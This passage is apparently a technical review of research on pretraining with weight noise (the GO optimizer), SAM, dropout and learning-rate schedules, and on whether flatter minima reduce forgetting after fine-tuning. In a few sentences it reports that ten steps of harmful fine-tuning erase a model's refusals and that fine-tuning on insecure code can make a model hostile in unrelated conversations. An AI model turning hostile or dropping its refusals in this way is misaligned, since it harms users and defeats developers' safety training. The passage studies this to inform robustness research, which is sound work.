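The deficit also complicates the result on forgetting. The GO model had learned the pretraining text less thoroughly than the AdamW model, so it may have had less to forget. A control would be to stop an AdamW model at an NLL of 2.97 and fine-tune it in the same way. If its loss also rose by about 0.40, the noise itself would not explain the reduced forgetting. A difference of 0.03 in pretraining loss is unlikely to account for a difference of 0.15 in forgetting, but this control would take little compute and would remove the doubt.

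### Is one comparison enough?

Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for their pretraining experiments. Repeating the same recipe with different random starting weights and a different order of texts produces a different model. The 0.15 difference in forgetting is probably too large to come from this variation, but the 27% could easily have been 20% or 35% in another pair of models.

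The baseline's settings are a bigger concern. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights to investigate repeated claims that new optimizers train 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. They argue that unequal tuning had distorted many of the earlier comparisons. In one widely used recipe, which goes back to GPT-3, they made AdamW train a model with 100 million weights up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate.

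Chen and colleagues' baseline is about the same size and uses a repository's settings, so it may well have the same weakness. With full training, a GPT-2 this small can reach a loss of about 2.85 on OpenWebText. The AdamW baseline stopped at 2.94, about 0.09 higher, which is three times the gap between AdamW and GO.

It's hard to tell whether better tuning would favour GO or AdamW. Repositories choose their settings for AdamW, and GO had to use the same ones. The injected noise raises Adam's estimate of the gradient's size, so GO probably took smaller useful steps at the same nominal learning rate. With a learning rate tuned for it, GO might have closed some of the gap in pretraining loss. But higher learning rates can steer training away from sharp minima on their own, so a better-tuned AdamW model might forget less than this one did, which would shrink GO's advantage.

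The long comparison used only one noise level, σ = 0.01. Testing several would show whether forgetting falls steadily as σ rises, and at what point the increase in pretraining loss outweighs the benefit. A steady fall would also be much stronger evidence that the noise reduces forgetting than any single pair of models can provide.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the small size of their models as a limitation. Even a modest open model such as Qwen2.5-7B has more than fifty times as many weights as theirs. They also find that larger models tolerate random weight noise better without any special training. GO may therefore add less to a large model, because ordinary pretraining already provides some of that tolerance. Alternatively, larger models may have more freedom to become flat without fitting the text worse, in which case the noise would harm their performance less. Nobody has pretrained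 a pair of large models, with and without GO, to test these possibilities.

No other group appears to have published a replication, even at the original size. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later pretraining paper with the same first author, examines whether pretraining ends near a minimum that all the data sources share or only at a minimum of their summed loss. Its aim is better performance on later tasks at the same pretraining loss, and it does not retest GO.

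Neither GPT-2 model had any safety training, and Alpaca is ordinary instruction data. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether a model pretrained with noise better retains its pretrained abilities. It did not test whether refusals would last longer in such a model.

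## Does tolerance of random noise predict tolerance of fine-tuning?

Tolerance of random noise only loosely predicts tolerance of fine-tuning. Pretraining with the GO optimizer made a small model more tolerant of both. But when Chen and colleagues compared six pretraining runs, the model that forgot the most after every kind of fine-tuning they tried had withstood noise much better than the ordinary baseline. Their data do not support their claim that the damage from random noise is an upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning. Such a bound would let a developer find the most damage honest users could do to a finished model by adding noise to it and measuring the effect.

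### Basins and cliffs

Researchers map a loss landscape by moving a trained model's weights in a chosen direction and testing the model at points along the way. Chen and colleagues did this for models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Along a random direction, each model's benchmark scores stay almost level within a region called a basin and collapse beyond it.

The loss landscape looks the same along almost any random direction, hence the name "most-case landscape". The damage from noise is a sum over many curved directions, so larger and smaller contributions largely cancel. If 1,000 equally curved directions accounted for the whole trace of the Hessian, the damage would typically vary by only about 4.5% from one draw of noise to the next.

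In the worst-case landscape, by contrast, the weights move in the direction found to harm the model most, and performance drops sharply almost as soon as they move.

A fine-tuning run changes the model's weights by some Δ, and moving the original model along Δ shows how the damage builds up. Chen and colleagues compared the directions produced by fine-tuning on benign data, on Alpaca and on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. All three lie between the random and worst cases, and the AdvBench direction is close to the worst.

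They also mapped a direction from fine-tuning on insecure code, meaning programs with security flaws that the answers don't mention. These data contain no openly harmful requests, yet training on them can make a model hostile in conversations unrelated to programming. A developer therefore can't always tell from the data whether a run will take a mild direction or a steep one, or whether a bound that covers only benign fine-tuning will apply. If "benign" just means that the run did little damage, the bound is true by definition.

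Chen and colleagues argue that pretraining creates a basin for basic language ability, and that later training creates other basins inside it for skills such as mathematics, coding and safety. A model can leave one of these inner basins and still write fluently. Noise during pretraining directly affects only the outer basin, because the inner ones form later, usually in training without noise.

It is therefore hard to give a model's basin a single size. Chen and colleagues use different values, σ = 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. Only 0.003 is plausible for coding in Qwen2.5-7B, where the score reached zero at σ = 0.006.

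Basins also grow with model size. They grow more in total distance than in σ, because the length of a random change is about σ√d, where d is the number of weights. At the same σ, noise moves a model with 7.6 billion weights nearly eight times as far as one with 127 million. But the larger model doesn't necessarily have more room for fine-tuning, because with Adam at a fixed learning rate, the length of a fine-tuning change also tends to grow with √d.

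### Why scores show basins but the loss does not

Chen and colleagues find basins in benchmark scores but not in the NLL, which rises smoothly from the start. A simple calculation shows how the same noise can produce both patterns.

Suppose a model answers a question by writing 100 tokens, always choosing the one with the highest logit. At each step, the right token's logit is 5 higher than that of its only rival, which gives the right token a probability of 99.3%. Noise in the weights changes this lead by a random amount whose typical size is proportional to σ. The answer is correct only if the right token stays ahead at all 100 steps. If we treat the changes as independent across steps, the results are as follows.

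| Typical shift in the lead | NLL per token | Answers with no wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.011 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.038 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.7% |

At a shift of 1, the NLL has already risen by more than half, but the score is still perfect. Between shifts of 1 and 3, the score falls to almost zero, while the NLL rises by only about 0.11. The score drops this sharply because an answer counts as wrong if any of its tokens is wrong, not because the model changes abruptly. The drop is somewhat more gradual on a real benchmark, because a model can often reach the right answer in different words.

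An unchanged score therefore doesn't mean that the change in weights had no effect. The model's margin for error may have shrunk, so that a further change, such as quantization after fine-tuning, lowers the score. This erosion shows up earlier in the NLL. But a user who only needs correct answers may not care about a small rise in NLL. Most of the evidence for basins comes from scores, so it doesn't transfer easily to the six-run comparison, which uses the NLL.

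### Is noise an upper bound on benign fine-tuning?

The argument for the upper-bound claim is that benign fine-tuning doesn't aim to damage old abilities, so it should do no more harm than a weight change of the same length in a random direction. A user who trains a model on cooking questions isn't trying to push the weights in a direction that destroys refusals, as an attacker might.

Fine-tuning is meant to change the model's outputs, but most directions in weight space hardly affect them. Suppose that only one of a model's 10,000 weights affects its output, and that the curvature of the pretraining loss is 1 for that weight and zero for the rest. A random change of length 1 moves the important weight by about 0.01, which raises the loss by 0.00005. Fine-tuning moves only the important weight, because the gradient for all the others is zero. A fine-tuning change of length 1 therefore raises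 the loss by 0.5, or 10,000 times as much, even if its purpose is harmless.

Real models are less extreme, but the same reasoning applies. If the new task uses some of the same internal mechanisms as the old ones, the directions that help most with the new task will tend to be ones in which the old loss is curved. So we should expect fine-tuning to do more damage per unit of distance than noise, even with benign data.

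The six-run comparison lets us check this, but its units make the difference easy to miss. Chen and colleagues give the noise in multiples of 10⁻³ per weight, which is a distance of √d × 10⁻³ for a model with d weights, and the fine-tuning distance in multiples of √d × 10⁻⁵. With 127 million weights, √d is about 11,270, so one unit of noise is a distance of 11.3 and one unit of fine-tuning is 0.113.

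For the model pretrained with AdamW, the losses after fine-tuning on Alpaca are nearly the same as the losses under noise at each corresponding multiple. Taken at face value, this means that fine-tuning did about as much damage as noise while moving the weights a hundredth as far. In the quadratic approximation, the curvature along the Alpaca direction would then be about 10,000 times the average.

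Such close agreement between two separate measurements is suspicious. One row of the published table may be a partial copy of the other, so I would not rely on the factor of 10,000.

The broader conclusion holds without it, because other rows show the same thing. One of the two SAM models had losses of 3.08, 3.16 and 3.31 at the first three Alpaca distances, a rise of 0.23. Random noise with a length of 113 raises the loss of an ordinary model of this size by only 0.08. Fine-tuning would have to go 1,000 units to cover even that distance.

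So at equal distances, fine-tuning on Alpaca does far more damage than random noise. This fits the landscape measurements, in which the fine-tuning directions lie between the random and worst cases.

A weaker version of the claim compares noise at the edge of a basin with fine-tuning at its usual distance. Fine-tuning usually stops far short of the edge. For example, the Alpaca run that moved Qwen2.5-7B by 3.14 covered about 2% of the distance at which random noise began to lower the model's math score. Benign fine-tuning may therefore do less damage than edge-of-basin noise in most cases, because it moves the model less.

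But fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when it moves the weights only a short distance. Ten steps of harmful fine-tuning are enough to destroy the same model's refusals, and benign data can weaken them too. Even the weaker version of the claim therefore looks unreliable for safety behaviour.

The gap between average and fine-tuning curvature also limits what pretraining noise can do. The ordinary 127-million-weight model has a trace of about 1,600, so its average curvature is about 0.0000126. A direction with 10,000 times that curvature (a doubtful figure, used here as an illustration) has a curvature of 0.126. With σ = 0.01, flattening it completely would lower the smoothed loss by about 0.000006, so the objective barely rewards flattening that direction alone. GO can reduce forgetting only if changes that lower the whole trace also flatten the directions that fine-tuning takes.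 Its 27% advantage after 300,000 steps suggests that they do to some extent.

### Six ways to pretrain the same model

The comparison covers six small models, each pretrained for 40,000 steps. One used AdamW, one used GO, two used SAM at different strengths, and two used continuous dropout, which multiplies activations by random numbers from a continuous range instead of setting some to zero. Chen and colleagues measured each model's NLL on pretraining text as they added more noise to the weights, and as fine-tuning moved the weights further from their pretrained values. They fine-tuned on Alpaca, C4 (a cleaned collection of web pages), mathematics and code.

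GO had the lowest loss at the largest distances, which is the best evidence in the comparison that training with noise helps with fine-tuning. The result holds beyond Alpaca and against other methods that disturb the model during training.

GO has less of an advantage at shorter distances, and SAM at a setting of 1.0 matched or beat it at several of them. This is partly because GO started with a higher loss, 3.11 before any fine-tuning compared with 3.05 for AdamW. On Alpaca, SAM's loss at the first distance was 3.08, still below GO's starting loss. A developer who expects only light fine-tuning might therefore prefer SAM if they have the extra compute, since GO makes up for its higher initial loss only when the weights move farther.

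Dropout is the clearest case against using noise tolerance as a predictor. Under noise strong enough to raise AdamW's loss to 7.41, the model trained with dropout at 0.1 had a loss of 4.97. Its loss without much noise was 3.06, almost the same as AdamW's, so it lost less than half as much. Yet this model had the highest loss of the six after all four kinds of fine-tuning. (The published table labels its noise results 0.4, evidently a misprint for 0.1. If the label were right, the mismatch would involve two different dropout models and would be weaker evidence.)

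One possible explanation is that redundancy protects a model against random noise but not against the coordinated changes that fine-tuning can make. Dropout discourages a network from relying on any single activation, so the network may learn to store the same information in many places. Suppose it reads a quantity by averaging 100 units. If noise shifts each unit independently by a typical amount s, the average typically shifts by only s/10. But fine-tuning can shift all 100 units by s in the same direction, because they all affect the output in the same way, and the average then shifts by the full s.

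That would explain why dropout failed to help with fine-tuning, but not why it did worse than AdamW. Larger weights don't explain the pattern either, because they would have made the model more tolerant of both noise and fine-tuning over a fixed distance. This particular model may also have been unusually fragile, which can't be checked without repeated runs.

Six models are too few to estimate how strongly the two kinds of tolerance are correlated. Even if the two were unrelated, six models would sometimes rank similarly on both by chance. A rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match exactly, would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If one model dropped from third place to last in one ranking and the other five kept their relative order, the correlation would fall to 0.66.

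The models also differ in how closely their training matches the test. GO trains with Gaussian weight noise, so its tolerance of that noise is unsurprising and may partly reflect that training. High tolerance in a model trained without noise might be a sign of a generally flatter loss. A fair study of whether noise tolerance predicts tolerance of fine-tuning would need many models that differ in other ways, such as their data, learning rate and length of training.

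Comparing models at equal distances also leaves out how much each one learned. The six methods could rank differently if a developer fine-tuned every model to the same performance on the new task.

### Longer pretraining can change both kinds of tolerance

Another way to test whether tolerance of noise predicts tolerance of fine-tuning is to vary the length of pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that pretraining a model beyond a certain point makes it worse after fine-tuning, even though the base model keeps improving. It also proves that, in a simplified setting, the loss under Gaussian weight noise eventually rises as pretraining continues.

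The setting is a linear network with two d × d layers that learns to copy a fixed linear map. Starting from very small weights, it learns the map's components one after another, strongest first. Learning a component of strength s lowers the squared error without noise by s². It also enlarges the weights in each layer, which amplifies the effect of noise in the other layer. If every weight receives noise with standard deviation γ, the expected error from the noise rises by 2dγ²s.

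Learning the component therefore makes the noisy network worse if s is less than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is 2. Learning a component of strength 5 lowers the clean error by 25 and adds 10 through the noise, so the noisy network improves. Learning a component of strength 1 lowers the clean error by only 1 and adds 2 through the noise, so the noisy network gets worse. Late in training, only weak components remain to be learned, and each new one improves the clean network but makes the noisy one worse.

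In this account, noise tolerance and fine-tuning tolerance decline together, which is evidence that they are connected. But the theorem covers only sufficiently strong noise, very small starting weights and a network far simpler than a language model. Tolerance also declines in this account because the network learns weak components that are easily swamped, and training with noise might counteract that. A network that minimised the noisy loss would be unlikely to learn a component that added more to that loss than it removed.

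Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend in their own models, whose basins widen as training goes on. Both results can be true, because the theorem guarantees only that the noisy loss rises after some point. The loss may fall before then, and shorter training may not reach that point. The different measures may also contribute to the different results. A model with no skill at a task has no basin for that task, so some widening is inevitable as the skill develops, whereas the theorem concerns a loss that counts every small error.

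### What a noise test is good for

A developer can run a noise test in minutes, since it needs no training data or gradients. It is a sensible way to test tolerance of disturbances that resemble noise, such as rounding errors. It can also reveal that a model is fragile in most directions, which makes it a poor candidate for fine-tuning.

Passing the random-noise test is much weaker evidence about fine-tuning than failing it. In a model with 127 million weights, a random change typically has only about 1/11,000 of its length along any given direction, so the test barely measures the effect of moving in the direction that fine-tuning will take. A developer choosing between GO, SAM and dropout would learn more from short fine-tuning runs on a few different datasets, all stopped at the same performance on the new task. To test refusals, those runs would have to include harmful data and measure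 compliance directly, because neither a wide basin for mathematics nor a low loss on web text shows how soon a model will start to answer harmful requests.

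## Do other routes to flat minima in pretraining reduce forgetting?

Other routes to flat minima do reduce forgetting, at least in small models. The best evidence comes from models pretrained with SAM, which disturbs the weights in the direction that raises the loss most. In one comparison by Watts and colleagues, a SAM model forgot 80% less than an ordinary model that had learned the same new task equally well. Higher learning rates and a shorter final decay of the learning rate also reduced forgetting, without extra computation. These experiments are larger and better controlled than the one on the GO optimizer, but none used Gaussian noise in training.

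### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* compares checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training assistants, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one. It also did worse on general tests such as ARC, where it scored about the same as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

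Checkpoints from a single run also differ in their learning rate, which falls during training. To remove this difference, the same paper tests separate models with 15 to 90 million weights, each pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens with a learning rate that fell to zero by the end. Gaussian noise of a fixed size raised perplexity more in the models pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect, whether the new data were mathematics, code or questions about social situations.

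At first, longer pretraining improved the base model faster than it increased the damage, so the fine-tuned model improved too. Past a certain point, the damage grew faster and the fine-tuned model got worse. This point came earlier with larger disturbances.

A developer could try to reduce forgetting by fine-tuning more gently. When the experimenters used the learning rate that worked best on each new task, longer pretraining still eventually made models worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets. On two of the six, it even made them worse at the new task.

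Some of this forgetting may be unrelated to flatness. The paper also analyses fine-tuning in its simplified linear network, which learns the components of a task one at a time. Suppose a component has strength 1 in the pretraining task and strength 3 in the new task. If pretraining stops before the network learns this component, its strength stays at zero during fine-tuning, and the squared error on the pretraining task is 1. If the network has learned it, fine-tuning moves its strength from 1 to 3, and the squared error on the pretraining task is (3 − 1)² = 4. The extra pretraining therefore makes the fine-tuned network worse at the pretraining task.

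A penalty for moving away from the pretrained network could hold the strength at 2, but both tasks would then have an error of 1. The two tasks require different outputs, so a flatter loss could not remove the conflict. Pretraining noise can only reduce forgetting that isn't necessary for learning the new task.

### Comparing models that have learned equally well

A model can avoid forgetting by learning almost nothing. Watts and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each pretrained model many times, with learning rates from one millionth to one hundredth, and recorded each run's loss on the new task and on pretraining text. The runs that no other run beats on both losses form the model's learning-forgetting frontier.

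Suppose two runs both reach a loss of 1.3 on the new task, but one has a pretraining loss of 3.6 and the other 3.9. Only the first can be on the frontier, because it learned just as much and forgot less. To compare two pretrained models, we pick a new-task loss that both can reach and see which has the lower pretraining loss there. The comparison of GO with AdamW did not use this method.

The study covers more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. The models follow the OLMo design, have 20, 60 or 150 million weights, and were pretrained on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. The five fine-tuning datasets cover code (StarCoder), school mathematics, more advanced mathematics, general instructions (Tülu-3) and music (MusicPile). Watts and colleagues tuned the pretraining learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM, which gave AdamW a slight advantage.

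SAM nevertheless had the better frontier across model sizes and datasets. The 80% figure comes from models with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on StarCoder raised the AdamW model's pretraining loss by about 0.5 and the SAM model's by about 0.1. The benefit was smallest on Tülu-3, probably because its text is closer to the pretraining data. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models were no better than the AdamW models and sometimes slightly worse.

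SAM's advantage on StarCoder grew as pretraining increased from 12 to 192 billion tokens. It was also larger in models with 60 and 150 million weights than in those with 20 million, with all pretrained on 800 tokens per weight. This is encouraging for larger models, although the range of sizes is narrow.

SAM needs about twice as much computation per step as AdamW, so a comparison at equal computation would let AdamW train on about twice as much text. This would probably not have helped AdamW in the longest runs, where more text was making its models more fragile.

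SAM might also have helped just by slowing training down, so that its models never reached the fragile stage. To test this, Watts and colleagues compared checkpoints with the same pretraining loss, required each to reach the same loss on the new task, and looked for the run that had forgotten least. The SAM models still forgot less. Once the AdamW models' pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43, further pretraining made them worse after fine-tuning on code, music and advanced mathematics, while the SAM models kept improving. GO has not been tested this way.

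SAM's benefit also adds to that of elastic weight consolidation, a fine-tuning method that estimates which weights matter most for the old task and penalises changes to them. Fine-tuning with this penalty gave a better frontier after pretraining with SAM than after pretraining with AdamW.

The SAM models also tolerated Gaussian noise and 4-bit quantization better. After 24 billion tokens of pretraining, quantization raised the loss by 0.14 in the AdamW model and 0.08 in the SAM model. Chen and colleagues' dropout model tolerated noise well but forgot the most after fine-tuning, whereas SAM both improved noise tolerance and reduced forgetting. A noise test may therefore be a fair guide to forgetting when comparing some training methods but not others.

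### A short SAM phase on a larger model

Watts and colleagues then took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either SAM or AdamW. SAM covered only about 1% of the model's training. They measured forgetting as the fall in the average score on ten general tests, again at matched loss on the new task. With SAM, the model forgot 31% less than with AdamW after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a mathematics dataset, 22% less after advanced mathematics and 35% less after Tülu-3. The paper's results section reports an improvement on all four datasets, but its conclusion reports none on the fourth, MusicPile.

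SAM also reduced the damage from 4-bit quantization by 40%, but most of that gain came from a single test.

| | AdamW | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests, before quantization | 43.2 | 42.9 |
| Average of ten tests, after quantization | 38.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K, before quantization | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| GSM8K, after quantization | 21.6 | 35.2 |

GSM8K accounts for about 80% of the difference between the two quantized models. Without it, SAM's benefit falls from 40% to about 17%. GSM8K may have such a large effect because it requires long written solutions, which a single wrong token can spoil. Each optimizer had only one training run at this scale, so a difference as small as the remaining 17% could partly be chance.

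### Learning rates can flatten the loss for free

Near a minimum, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weights' distance from it by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the curvature. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights cannot settle there. A learning rate of 0.001 therefore rules out minima with curvature above 2,000, while 0.0003 allows curvatures up to about 6,700.

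Adam rescales each weight's step, so these exact numbers don't apply to it. But *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar limit for optimizers with fixed rescaling. Under both limits, higher learning rates exclude sharper minima.

Watts and colleagues varied the peak learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.003 in models with 60 million weights. A rate of 0.0003 gave the best base model, but higher rates kept improving the frontier on StarCoder.

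They also varied annealing, the final phase in which the learning rate falls. The base model was best when annealing took up 20% of training, but forgetting was lowest at 5%, the shortest they tried. Using SAM only during annealing gave much of the benefit of using it throughout. With annealing at 10% of training, this added only about 10% to the training compute.

Annealing matters so much because the loss becomes sharper during it. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tracked the trace of the Hessian for a model with 160 million weights. The trace stayed nearly level while the learning rate was constant, then rose abruptly when the learning rate fell.

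Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation based on the randomness of ordinary training. Each batch of text gives a slightly different gradient, which jostles the weights. The strength of this jostling, τ, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In their simplified theory, training tends to end up in the basin with the lowest value of

L + (τ/2)·log det H,

where L is the loss at the bottom and log det H is the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures. When τ is large, width matters more, and when τ is small, depth matters more.

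For example, suppose basin A has a loss of 3.00 and basin B has a loss of 3.01, but B has half the curvature in 1,000 directions. The sum of the log curvatures is then lower in B by 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. Training favours B if τ is above roughly 0.00003 and A if it is below. Lowering the learning rate can therefore make training favour A, the deeper, sharper basin.

The theory assumes a vanishingly small learning rate and enough time to move between basins, and real training has neither. But experiments supported its main prediction about τ. Dividing the learning rate by 16 and multiplying the batch size by 16 produced almost the same loss curve.

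Given these results, pretraining noise needs to be compared with a stronger baseline. A higher peak learning rate or shorter annealing might have reduced the AdamW model's forgetting in the GO comparison without any noise. It is an open question whether noise reduces forgetting beyond what a well-chosen learning rate achieves.

### Does lower curvature explain the gains?

Lower curvature probably explains much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues found that, in models fine-tuned on code, the curvature along the fine-tuning path grew with the length of pretraining, but more slowly with SAM. It fell steadily as the peak learning rate rose. They conclude that SAM works by flattening the loss in the direction of fine-tuning, not by reducing how far the weights move.

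The first half of this conclusion has good support. The second half does not follow from the curvature measurements, because a model can both have lower curvature and move a shorter distance.

The curvature measurements may also exaggerate the effect. The quadratic formula overestimates forgetting most for AdamW models with long pretraining, which is also where SAM has its largest advantage, so it probably overstates the gap between the two optimizers.

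### Weight decay helps a model learn, but not always remember

The usual strength of weight decay in pretraining is 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights using different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. Models pretrained with stronger decay learned the new tasks better. On reasoning tasks, the best strength was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140.

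As with SAM, the model with the lowest pretraining loss was not always the best one to fine-tune. At 140 tokens per weight, the pretraining loss was 2.609 with a decay of 0.1 and 2.621 with a decay of 0.3, but the model trained with 0.3 did better after fine-tuning. A decay of 1.0 raised the loss to 2.706 but still gave better results on the new tasks than 0.1.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the models kept their old abilities, by comparing scores on five general tests before and after fine-tuning. The models that learned best usually had higher general scores after fine-tuning, but some of them had dropped further from their original scores. Weight decay can therefore improve the final model without reducing forgetting.

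One of the 12 tasks was safety training. The models learned from 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, and those pretrained with stronger decay generally gave less harmful answers afterwards. This is evidence that they learn safe behaviour more easily, but it doesn't show whether they would keep it. A model that does so might also pick up harmful behaviour more easily.

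It is also unclear whether weight decay flattens the loss, since shrinking the weights that feed a normalization layer makes the loss sharper. Smaller weights also make each fine-tuning step proportionally larger, which could help the model learn. This is unlikely to fully explain weight decay's advantage, because the advantage remained when Han and colleagues varied the fine-tuning learning rate sixfold and compared each model at its best setting. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the damage from quantization at a similar base loss, but less than a higher learning rate did.

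### Does long training widen basins or make models fragile?

Chen and colleagues saw basins widen as pretraining went on. They suggest that continuing to train after the loss has nearly stopped improving could make a model more robust to fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* suggests the opposite. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

| Study | Tokens per weight | Learning rate | Main measure | Effect of longer training |
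|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | About 160 in the shorter runs | Possibly still high | Benchmark scores | Basins widened |
| Zhou and colleagues | 50 to 1,000 | Constant after the start | Loss under random weight changes | Basins widened early, then depended on batch size |
| *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* | About 130 to 4,300 in the main small models | Fell to zero | Perplexity after noise or fine-tuning | Models became more fragile |
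| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues | About 75 to 625 in their own 160-million-weight models | Constant, then falling | Quantization error | Little change until the learning rate fell |

Whether a study measures score or loss could matter. As a model improves, its right answers gain a larger lead over the wrong ones, so its score may stay high under more noise even if its loss has become more sensitive. But Zhou and colleagues saw basins widen in the loss itself, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

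The fragility also grows with longer pretraining when measured by NLL, so it is not an artefact of using perplexity. If the NLL rises by Δ, a perplexity of P rises by P(e^Δ − 1). Longer pretraining lowers P, yet the rise in perplexity grows, so Δ must be growing too.

The amount of text is a more promising explanation. The widening that Zhou and colleagues describe happens mainly early in training, whereas OLMo-1B began to decline after about 2,500 tokens per weight. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or only about 430 tokens per weight. A loss that flattens early and sharpens late would fit these results. But the small models in the overtraining experiments became steadily more sensitive to noise from the lowest token budget upwards, in a range that overlaps with the other studies.

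The learning-rate schedule probably explains more. Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the start in the runs whose basins they mapped, while the learning rate for the small overtrained models ended at zero. The repository that Chen and colleagues used spreads learning-rate decay over 600,000 steps by default. If they kept that setting, the learning rate was still a little over half its peak at 300,000 steps, so they may have observed basins widening before the phase that sharpens them.

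Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its quantization error rose early, changed little after that, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. In their own models with 160 million weights, they began lowering the learning rate at different points in a run of 100 billion tokens, and the final quantization error was about the same each time. But with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, the error grew with the amount of text.

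These are measurements of quantization, which resembles random noise more than fine-tuning does. But the annealing experiments by Watts and colleagues show that the schedule also affects forgetting. Their longer runs also used lower learning rates. For models with 60 million weights, the rate that gave the best base model fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. Part of the fragility they attribute to more text may therefore come from the lower rate. This doesn't affect their comparison of SAM with AdamW, because both used the same rate at each length.

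The learning rate schedule may not account for everything, since Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues still saw some growth in quantization error in models with 70 million weights trained at a constant rate followed by decay. Even so, the length of training is not enough to predict whether a model will be robust or fragile without considering how the learning rate ends.

### How far the results carry over to weight noise

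The SAM experiments make it much more plausible that flattening the loss in pretraining reduces forgetting, but they are weaker evidence that Gaussian noise would flatten it in the right directions. At the strength Watts and colleagues used, SAM moves the weights a distance of only ρ = 0.05, while noise with σ = 0.01 moves a model with 60 million weights about 77. But SAM's whole disturbance is in one direction. In the quadratic approximation, SAM penalises the curvature in that direction by ρ²/2, or 0.00125 per unit, which is 25 times the noise's penalty of 0.00005.

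SAM's direction comes from the gradient on real text, so it may be closer to the direction of fine-tuning than a random direction is. If so, SAM could reduce forgetting by much more than weight noise. The 80% for SAM and the 27% for GO aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models, datasets and ways of measuring forgetting. In the one direct comparison, by Chen and colleagues, neither method was better at every fine-tuning distance.

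Weight noise may have one advantage over the randomness of ordinary training. The noise from random batches fades as the learning rate falls, just when the loss becomes sharper, while the penalty from weight noise, (σ²/2)·Tr(H), keeps the same strength as long as σ is constant. Most of GO's benefit might therefore come from the noise added during annealing, as most of SAM's seems to. If so, a developer could add noise only at the end of pretraining and keep most of the benefit while avoiding most of the increase in pretraining loss.

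Nobody appears to have tested whether Gaussian noise during pretraining reduces forgetting in a language model. The OLMo-2-1B experiment would be a good template, with Gaussian noise in place of SAM and a third model trained with shorter annealing and no noise. The new experiment would also need a separate test of refusals, because none of these studies gave a model safety training and then tried to remove it.

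## Does it matter where the noise is injected?

Where the noise is injected matters a great deal, because a model mostly becomes robust to the kind of disturbance it trained with. Noise on the input makes a model more robust to misleading text, and noise that imitates rounding makes it more robust to compression, but neither kind of robustness is the same as keeping old abilities while fine-tuning changes the weights. Among methods that inject random noise during pretraining, only weight noise and continuous dropout seem to have published tests of forgetting, both by Chen and colleagues on small models. The evidence on noise injected elsewhere is indirect. The most useful evidence comes from computer vision, where fine-tuning erased most of the robustness produced by one kind of noisy pretraining and almost none of that produced by another.

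### Dropout disturbs large weights most

Dropout multiplies each activation by a random number m. At a dropout rate of p, m is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. m has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p), so at the common rate of 0.1 the standard deviation of the noise is a third of the activation's size.

For a single token, applying dropout to the activations has the same effect as disturbing the weights. A layer multiplies each activation x by a weight w and adds up the results. Dropout multiplies x by a random factor m, and w·(m·x) equals (m·w)·x, so it effectively changes the weight by (m − 1)·w, which is proportional to the weight. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.1 typically changes by 0.033 and a weight of 0.001 by 0.00033. Gaussian weight noise with σ = 0.01 would change both by about 0.01.

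Dropout also multiplies all the weights leading out of a unit by the same factor, whereas the GO optimizer draws an independent number for each weight. Dropout usually draws separate random numbers for each token, so no single change to the weights would reproduce its effect on a whole text.

Dropout has the advantage that its disturbance grows with the weights, whereas a network can make Gaussian noise of fixed size harmless by enlarging its weights. But dropout hardly disturbs small weights, although fine-tuning with Adam moves small and large weights by similar amounts. This drawback can't fully explain why continuous dropout led to so much forgetting in Chen and colleagues' comparison, because the same model tolerated Gaussian noise well, and Gaussian noise disturbs small weights too.

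### Pretraining without dropout works better

Developers adopted dropout to stop networks from memorising training data they saw many times. Large language models usually see each text only once, so there is little overfitting to prevent. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout still helps. They pretrained Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, and BERT, an older kind of model that learns to fill in missing words.

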